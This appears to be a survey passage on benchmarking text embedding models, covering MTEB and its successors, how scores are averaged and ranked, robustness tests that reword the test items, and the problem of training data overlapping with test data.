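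They concede that researchers build more efficient models anyway, but argue that the incentive for this work comes from outside the leaderboard. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and, by its creators' measure, keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. They would require every submission to report its size, speed and energy use, and they suggest letting readers set their own weights and re-rank the systems. Reporting these figures is easier than re-ranking because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much accuracy a faster response is worth.

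The method used to combine scores can change which model ranks first. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on GLUE and ranked them with weights of 0.4 for performance, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.3 for fairness. DeBERTa had the best average score, but DistilBERT came first in the weighted Borda count. When they ranked the models within each of the three criteria before combining the results, ALBERT came first.

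Computing requirements matter especially for sentence embeddings, because people often use them for their speed. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks the much slower cross-encoder higher.

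## MTEB: a large suite for comparing text embeddings

*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which accepts any model that takes a list of texts and returns one vector for each. This requirement keeps cross-encoders off the leaderboard. A text may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole article. The model's weights stay frozen, and the only training is of a small classifier in some of the tests.

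MTEB was meant to change how developers reported results. Sentence-BERT and SimCSE had reported scores only on STS and classification, which didn't show whether the models worked well for search or for grouping documents. SentEval has no search or clustering tasks. Groups that tested more widely wrote their own code for each task, so a better score could come from the code instead of the model. MTEB lets developers test models on 58 datasets in 112 languages with the same software.

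In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to more than 500 datasets in over 250 languages, then built smaller benchmarks from it. To choose the datasets, they fitted a regression that predicts models' scores on one dataset from their scores on the others, dropped the most predictable dataset, and repeated. The multilingual benchmark has 132 datasets and the new English one, version 2, has 41. Using fewer datasets and smaller document collections cut the running time for a model with 7 billion parameters from as much as two days to about three hours, though the shorter run used a faster processor. The old and new English benchmarks rank models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

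### Eight kinds of score from the same vectors

| Type of task | What the program does with the vectors | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Sorts a collection of documents by their cosine with a query | nDCG@10 |
| Reranking | Sorts a short list of relevant and irrelevant texts by their cosine with a query | Mean average precision |
| STS | Takes the cosine of two texts | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
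| Pair classification | Takes the cosine of two texts, where duplicates or paraphrases should score higher than other pairs | Average precision |
| Summarisation | Takes the highest cosine between a machine summary and the human ones | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
| Bitext mining | Finds the closest sentence in another language | F1 |
| Clustering | Sorts the vectors into groups | V-measure |
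| Classification | Trains a logistic regression on labelled vectors | Accuracy |

nDCG@10 is a version of the nDCG measure from the 2016 STS experiment that considers only the first ten results. In its usual form, a relevant document in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) before the division by the best possible sum. If a query has one relevant document and it comes third, the score is 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5. Average precision notes the share of relevant texts so far each time the program reaches a relevant one. If the two relevant texts on a list come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

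For clustering, the program uses k-means, an algorithm that places k centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its vectors and repeats. It gets the correct number of groups k in advance. The V-measure combines homogeneity h (whether each group contains only one label) and completeness c (whether all texts with one label are in the same group):

V = 2hc / (h + c)

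Suppose the texts cover two topics equally and the program splits each topic into two equal groups. Every group contains only one topic, so h = 1, but each topic is spread over two groups, so c = 0.5 and V = 0.67.

Six of MTEB's eight task types use the cosine between embeddings directly. Classification trains a logistic regression on the embeddings, which suits averaged BERT vectors better than the cosine does, as it did in SentEval. Averaged BERT vectors score 61.7 on MTEB's classification datasets, against 57.3 for averaged GloVe vectors, but 10.6 on retrieval, against 21.6. Their advantage on classification may be smaller now, because MTEB has cut the classifier's training data to eight examples per label, as *PTEB* notes.

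MTEB has also relaxed its rule that every model must return vectors. Version 2 of the software, announced in October 2025 (MTEB, 2025), has better support for cross-encoders, so a reranking score no longer has to come from an embedding.

### Two averages and a Borda rank

Researchers combine the scores in three ways. Mean (Task) averages the scores on all the datasets, called tasks in MTEB. Mean (Task Type) first averages the scores within each task type and then averages those results, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains. Enevoldsen and colleagues also rank models by Borda count, a voting rule that uses only the models' order on each dataset.

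The two averages can rank models differently. In the 2022 English results, SGPT-5.8B, a GPT-style model adapted for search, averages 58.8 over the 56 datasets, and the smaller encoder MPNet averages 57.8. Averaged over the seven task types, MPNet scores 57.5 and SGPT 57.2. SGPT is 6 points better on retrieval, which supplies 15 of the 56 datasets but is only one of the seven types. MPNet is nearly 3 points better on summarisation, whose single dataset has eight times as much weight in the second average as in the first.

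The weight of STS also depends on the average.

| Benchmark | STS datasets | Share of Mean (Task) | Share of Mean (Task Type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB English, 2022 | 10 of 56 | 18% | 14% |
| MMTEB, multilingual | 16 of 132 | 12% | 12.5% |
| MMTEB, languages of India | 1 of 23 | 4% | 14% |

Developers of sentence embeddings once reported the STS score on its own, but it now makes up about an eighth of the multilingual result. Classification has the most datasets, 43 of the 132.

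In the Borda ranking of 12 multilingual models, first place on a dataset appears to earn 12 points and last place 1. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct came first with 1,375 points over 132 datasets, or 10.4 per dataset. It has 560 million parameters but beat two models with 7 billion, apparently because its pretraining covered 100 languages and theirs was mostly English. Multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth by Borda count but eighth on both averages. It was the best of the 12 on pair classification but far behind on retrieval (39.8, compared with 54.1 for multilingual-e5-large), and a Borda count limits the effect of losing by a wide margin.

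None of the three methods shows how uncertain a ranking is. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* states that an average over datasets with different metrics is poorly suited to significance testing.

### How far one type of task predicts another

Muennighoff and colleagues found that no model was best on all seven English task types. One can measure the disagreement by ranking the models in their results table on each type and correlating that ranking with the one for STS. The last column leaves out the six weakest models on STS, which include GloVe and plain BERT.

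| Type of task | Correlation with STS, all 31 models | Correlation with STS, 25 best models on STS |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Clustering | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Pair classification | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Reranking | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Retrieval | 0.41 | −0.08 |

Dropping the weakest models narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower correlations. Even so, among the 25 models someone might have considered using, STS scores did not help predict retrieval scores. Reranking scores, by contrast, correlated at 0.87 with retrieval scores across all 31 models. Many of the 31 are different sizes of the same model, so they amount to fewer than 31 independent cases.

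These results differ from those of the earlier experiments, where STS scores predicted passage retrieval well (0.83) and classification rather poorly (0.21 to 0.53). The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Nearly half the models in *Just Rank* were post-processed versions with inflated STS scores, while MTEB includes many models trained specifically for search.

SimCSE is the clearest case of a model that does well on STS but poorly on retrieval. The version trained on NLI data scored 79.1 on STS, compared with 61.9 for GloVe, but its retrieval score of 21.8 was almost the same as GloVe's 21.6.

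Training data seems to be the main reason some models do better on STS and others on retrieval. ST5 and GTR both use the encoder of Google's T5 model and differ only in their fine-tuning data. ST5 was fine-tuned on NLI pairs, and GTR on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and matching passages. The largest ST5 scores 82.6 on STS and 42.2 on retrieval, and the largest GTR scores 78.4 and 48.5. A search query and the document that answers it look quite different, while the sentences in an NLI or STS pair are the same kind of text. On one retrieval dataset where the queries and documents are all Quora questions, the NLI version of SGPT-5.8B beat the MS MARCO version.

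### Choosing a model in 2026

Newer guides to choosing an embedding model come to similar conclusions. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, measured English retrieval and found that two models trained for similarity, LaBSE and a multilingual MPNet, did much worse than search models despite competitive similarity scores. A hosted commercial model did best, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.638, and the best open model scored within 0.09 of it. The commercial model took 7 to 14 times as long per query as the open models. Baidya also finds that no single model wins on every type of task, but the models in that comparison come from MTEB's own pool, so this finding isn't fresh evidence.

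In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) tested 26 embedding models and ten large language models on samples from 37 MTEB datasets. The embedding model SFR-2 had the highest classification (90.8) and clustering (66.7) scores, but its STS score (77.9) was the lowest of the ten leading embedding models. Across those ten, STS and retrieval rankings correlate at 0.43, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

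| Type of task | Best language model | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| Clustering | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| STS | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Pair classification | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 56.0 |

Averaged over the task types, the best language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scores 77.6 and the best embedding model (Octen-8B) 77.2, a difference well within noise. One pass over the benchmark cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with Octen. The test conditions weren't equal for every task. In classification, the embedding models could use labelled training examples, while the language models got only an instruction. In retrieval, the collections had at most 415 documents, so a language model could read all of them at once, which would be impractical for a real search engine.

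It is more practical to have an embedding model find a shortlist and a language model reorder it. On BRIGHT, whose queries need reasoning to answer, this raised nDCG@10 from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, which has more ordinary search tasks, a strong embedding model alone scored 63.1, higher than the best reordered list at 60.3. El Assadi and colleagues therefore recommend language models for searches that need reasoning, and embeddings for similarity, classification and clustering, where the cost difference strongly supports their use.

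### Rewording the test items

A model can score well on a fixed test set partly because it is familiar with the wording. *PTEB* has a language model rewrite the items each time someone runs the test. Current models scored slightly lower on the rewritten items, but this drop matters only if the rewrites preserve the original meaning.

The team used the human STS ratings to check this. Three open language models rated the similarity of STS pairs, and Gemma 3 27B's ratings agreed most closely with the human ones (a Spearman correlation of 83.2). Gemma then rated paraphrases by all three models. Its own averaged 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the original and changed more words than the other models' paraphrases. Because Gemma had rated its own paraphrases, three other models rated them too, with averages from 4.22 to 4.68. The paraphrases are therefore mostly faithful, but some probably lose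 or change details.

Five embedding models each took the STS tests in their original wording and in six reworded versions. The table shows averages over nine datasets.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 | −5.0 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | −5.1 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 81.5 | 78.8 | −2.7 |
| all-mpnet-base | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 |
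| embeddinggemma-300m | 69.3 | 67.6 | −1.7 |

The order stays the same, but the gap between first and third place shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.1. On five of the nine datasets, a different model comes first after rewording. Some of these changes are noise. On the 2013 data, for example, e5-mistral leads mxbai by 0.16 points, less than the typical variation between two rewordings. Scores fall much further on the 2012 data, by 10.5 points on average and 14.2 for Qwen3. The organisers had picked many of those pairs for their shared spelling, so rewording may have removed a cue the models relied on.

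Frank and Afli, who also created *PTEB*, apply eight changes instead of one in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), grouped into three axes. For wording and style, a language model paraphrases the text, translates it into another language and back, or switches between formal and informal style. For length, it expands the text, summarises it, or does both in turn. For language, it translates all texts into the same random language, or each text into its own random language.

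People rated 100 examples of each change, giving averages of 4.09 out of 5 for quality and 4.42 for fluency. A separate check on the STS Benchmark tested whether the official ratings still fit the changed pairs. After paraphrasing, 88% of the similarity ratings were within one point of the rating for the original pair, and the average difference was 0.65 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Much of that difference may be ordinary disagreement between ratings, since the average rating hardly moved (2.36 before and 2.28 after), but some of the loss could still come from changed meaning.

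The English test covered 11 models and 19 datasets, and scores fell by 8.4 points on average. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. The 8.4-point average overstates the problem for English-only use, because the largest losses come from translating the texts, which English-only models can't handle. Without the language changes, the loss is 4.6 points. The multilingual test covered nine models and 13 datasets, and scores fell by about 2 points, or 2.7 without the language changes.

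The losses also differ by kind of change. Length changes lowered the English scores of every model except Llama-Nemotron-8B, which they barely affected. In three families of models, the larger versions scored higher but mostly still lost around five points under HTEB's changes. A single leaderboard score hides these differences, and Frank and Afli want benchmarks to report a separate score for each kind of change. That would help a company whose customers write short, informal messages in several languages. Separate scores wouldn't show which model is best overall, because the three kinds of change may not matter equally, though HTEB's total weights them equally.

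### Changing the ranking rule and the datasets

The third test keeps the same items but changes how the scores are converted into a ranking. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, downloaded the scores behind MTEB's multilingual leaderboard on 26 December 2025. For each type of task, they kept only open models whose developers reported no training on the datasets for that type.

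They ranked the models in 15 ways, combining five methods with three sets of dataset weights. The methods include a weighted average, a comparison with an imaginary model that has the best score on every dataset, and comparisons between pairs of models. One set weights all datasets equally, and the other two are derived from the scores.

They also varied the datasets. They grouped datasets on which the models rank almost identically (a correlation above 0.9), then randomly drew one dataset from each group. Five of the nine English clustering datasets fall into one group, and four of those five consist of scientific preprints. The other four datasets each form their own group. The group of five has 56% of the weight in English clustering under a plain average, but 20% when one dataset is drawn per group.

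The measure of stability is the variance of a model's rank r over the K ranking methods, and likewise over the different draws of datasets:

stability of model i = Var(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

A model that ranks 1st, 2nd, 1st and 2nd under four methods has a rank variance of 0.25, while one that ranks 1st, 6th, 2nd and 7th has a variance of 6.5, although both can be first on a leaderboard that uses only one method. A low variance alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that always comes last has a variance of 0.

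The study finds a few models that perform well consistently. Qwen3-Embedding-8B leads on classification and pair classification in all five languages examined in detail (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish) under every choice of method. In English retrieval, bilingual-embedding-large was the only model that stayed near the top when both the method and the datasets changed. In bitext mining, bge-m3 was the only such model in all five languages.

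In French clustering, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b stayed at the top of the ranking almost regardless of method. A middle group, mostly based on the language model Mistral 7B, changed rank more when the datasets changed, and multilingual-e5-large ranked low and changed rank a lot. This evidence is limited because French has four clustering datasets in two groups, so each draw left only two datasets for ranking the models.

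Such a check is impossible for most languages, because 798 of the 1,037 languages in the data have only one dataset. For languages with several, the leaderboard seems reliable for finding the handful of models that are good at a given type of task, but not for ranking them exactly.

### How test data gets into training sets

Rewording and re-ranking can't fix scores that come from training on the test. *PTEB* distinguishes two ways this happens. In contamination, the training data includes test items, so the model has already seen the answers. In overtraining, developers deliberately focus training on the kinds of data that the benchmark uses, and the model does well there and worse elsewhere.

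Near copies of test items are a problem because they are hard to find. *PTEB* cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which rephrased test items passed the usual contamination checks, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter language model to GPT-4's level on the benchmark. Rewriting the test items at evaluation time should make memorising their wording less useful, but a model could still benefit from facts, topics or labelling habits it learned from a rephrased copy.

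A more common but less blatant problem with MTEB is that many of its datasets come with a training set from the same source, and developers train on it. The model never sees the test items, but it learns what that dataset counts as a duplicate question or a relevant passage, much as BERT learned Quora's conventions from GLUE's training data.

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2022 that MPNet and MiniLM did far better than bigger models on SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, probably because the two models had been trained on parts of it. They ignored such overlaps because they expected an average over many datasets to make them insignificant. Later evidence suggests that overlaps can still affect the average. When Enevoldsen and colleagues built the second English benchmark, they left out MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers so often train on them. Three small English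 models then did worse, probably because they had been trained on both datasets.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, plotted models' average scores on the old English benchmark against a measure of overlap that they call the zero-shot score:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number that the model's developers trained on. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a z of about 95% on the second English benchmark because its developers trained on two of the 41 datasets. The top models on the old benchmark ranked highest because they were trained on its tasks, and Chung and colleagues warn that lower-ranked models may do better on unfamiliar data.

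The measure is coarse, as they admit. It counts a dataset the same whether developers used a hundred of its examples or all of them, and it misses near copies from other sources. It also depends on what developers disclose.

When the maintainers first used the score as a filter, their leaderboard showed only models with a z of 100% and models whose training data was unknown. This removed models whose developers had reported some overlap but kept those whose developers had reported nothing. Users objected, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a display of each model's score. In the January 2025 discussion, orionw (2025), a contributor, had suggested that companies could certify, without publishing their data, that they hadn't trained on the benchmark. That would be better than silence, though nobody outside the company could check it.

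### Reproducible results and private test sets

The maintainers have also changed how scores reach the leaderboard. Developers used to publish their own results on their models' web pages, and MTEB collected them. Now each model needs a reference implementation, code that anyone can run to get the vectors. Other contributors can question a result before it is added. Each result is stored with the versions of the model, the dataset and the software.

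Attempts to reproduce a model's reported scores can fail even when the developers reported them honestly, because models need to be run in different ways. Some expect the word "query:" or "passage:" before each text, others need a different instruction for each type of task, and others leave their vectors unnormalised. The BGE models scored well below their developers' figures until the maintainers added support for such prefixes. Reproduction is a weaker check for models that run only on a company's servers, because users have to trust that the company keeps serving the same version.

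A model trained on the test data can still have reproducible scores. Keeping the test items secret, as Stanford does with SQuAD, is a stronger safeguard. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) argued that existing benchmarks struggle to measure performance on unseen data, and presented a retrieval benchmark that combines open and private datasets. These cover fields such as law, finance, healthcare and code. A model that does much better on the open datasets than on the private ones has probably benefited from training on the open ones, though the private ones could also be harder.

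Keeping test items private conflicts with MTEB's other rules, because outsiders can't check the items for errors or rerun the test, and developers have to ask the maintainers for a score. According to a note on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private results. The accompanying change to MTEB's code replaces it with the average over the public datasets. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* used only RTEB's 16 open datasets. RTEB covers a wider range of subjects than older retrieval tests, but until the private column returns, it offers no more protection against training on the test.

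### The maintainers' case for a shared suite

Chung and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that maintainers can correct a shared benchmark if they treat it as software that needs constant repair. When someone finds mislabelled or duplicate items, the maintainers publish a new version of the dataset and track which results belong to which version. A dataset that a single research group posts with its paper rarely gets this maintenance. More than 170 people have contributed to MTEB, and it covers many languages that no single laboratory would have tested. Before accepting a new dataset, the MMTEB team ran two small multilingual models on it and looked for errors if the scores were near chance, near perfect or nearly equal.

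The maintainers also see the leaderboard as a way for businesses to find a suitable model. The evidence supports this only in part, because the model with the best overall average may be poor for a particular purpose. The leaderboard also has a column for each type of task, and MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* lists separate suites for Japanese, chemistry, computer code, long documents and the human comparison HUME, among others. A business that starts from the column or suite closest to its intended use avoids most of this problem, and can then test the few best models there on its own data.

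The maintainers acknowledge that MTEB doesn't test for social bias and covers the arts, culture and health thinly, and that some updates broke users' existing code without warning. Enevoldsen and colleagues add that human translations of English datasets may favour models that learned mostly from English or translated text.

Sharing the suite also makes it easier to criticise. *PTEB* and HTEB both rewrite MTEB's datasets, and Gjorgjevikj and colleagues compared 15 ranking methods without running any models, because the scores for every model and dataset were already public.
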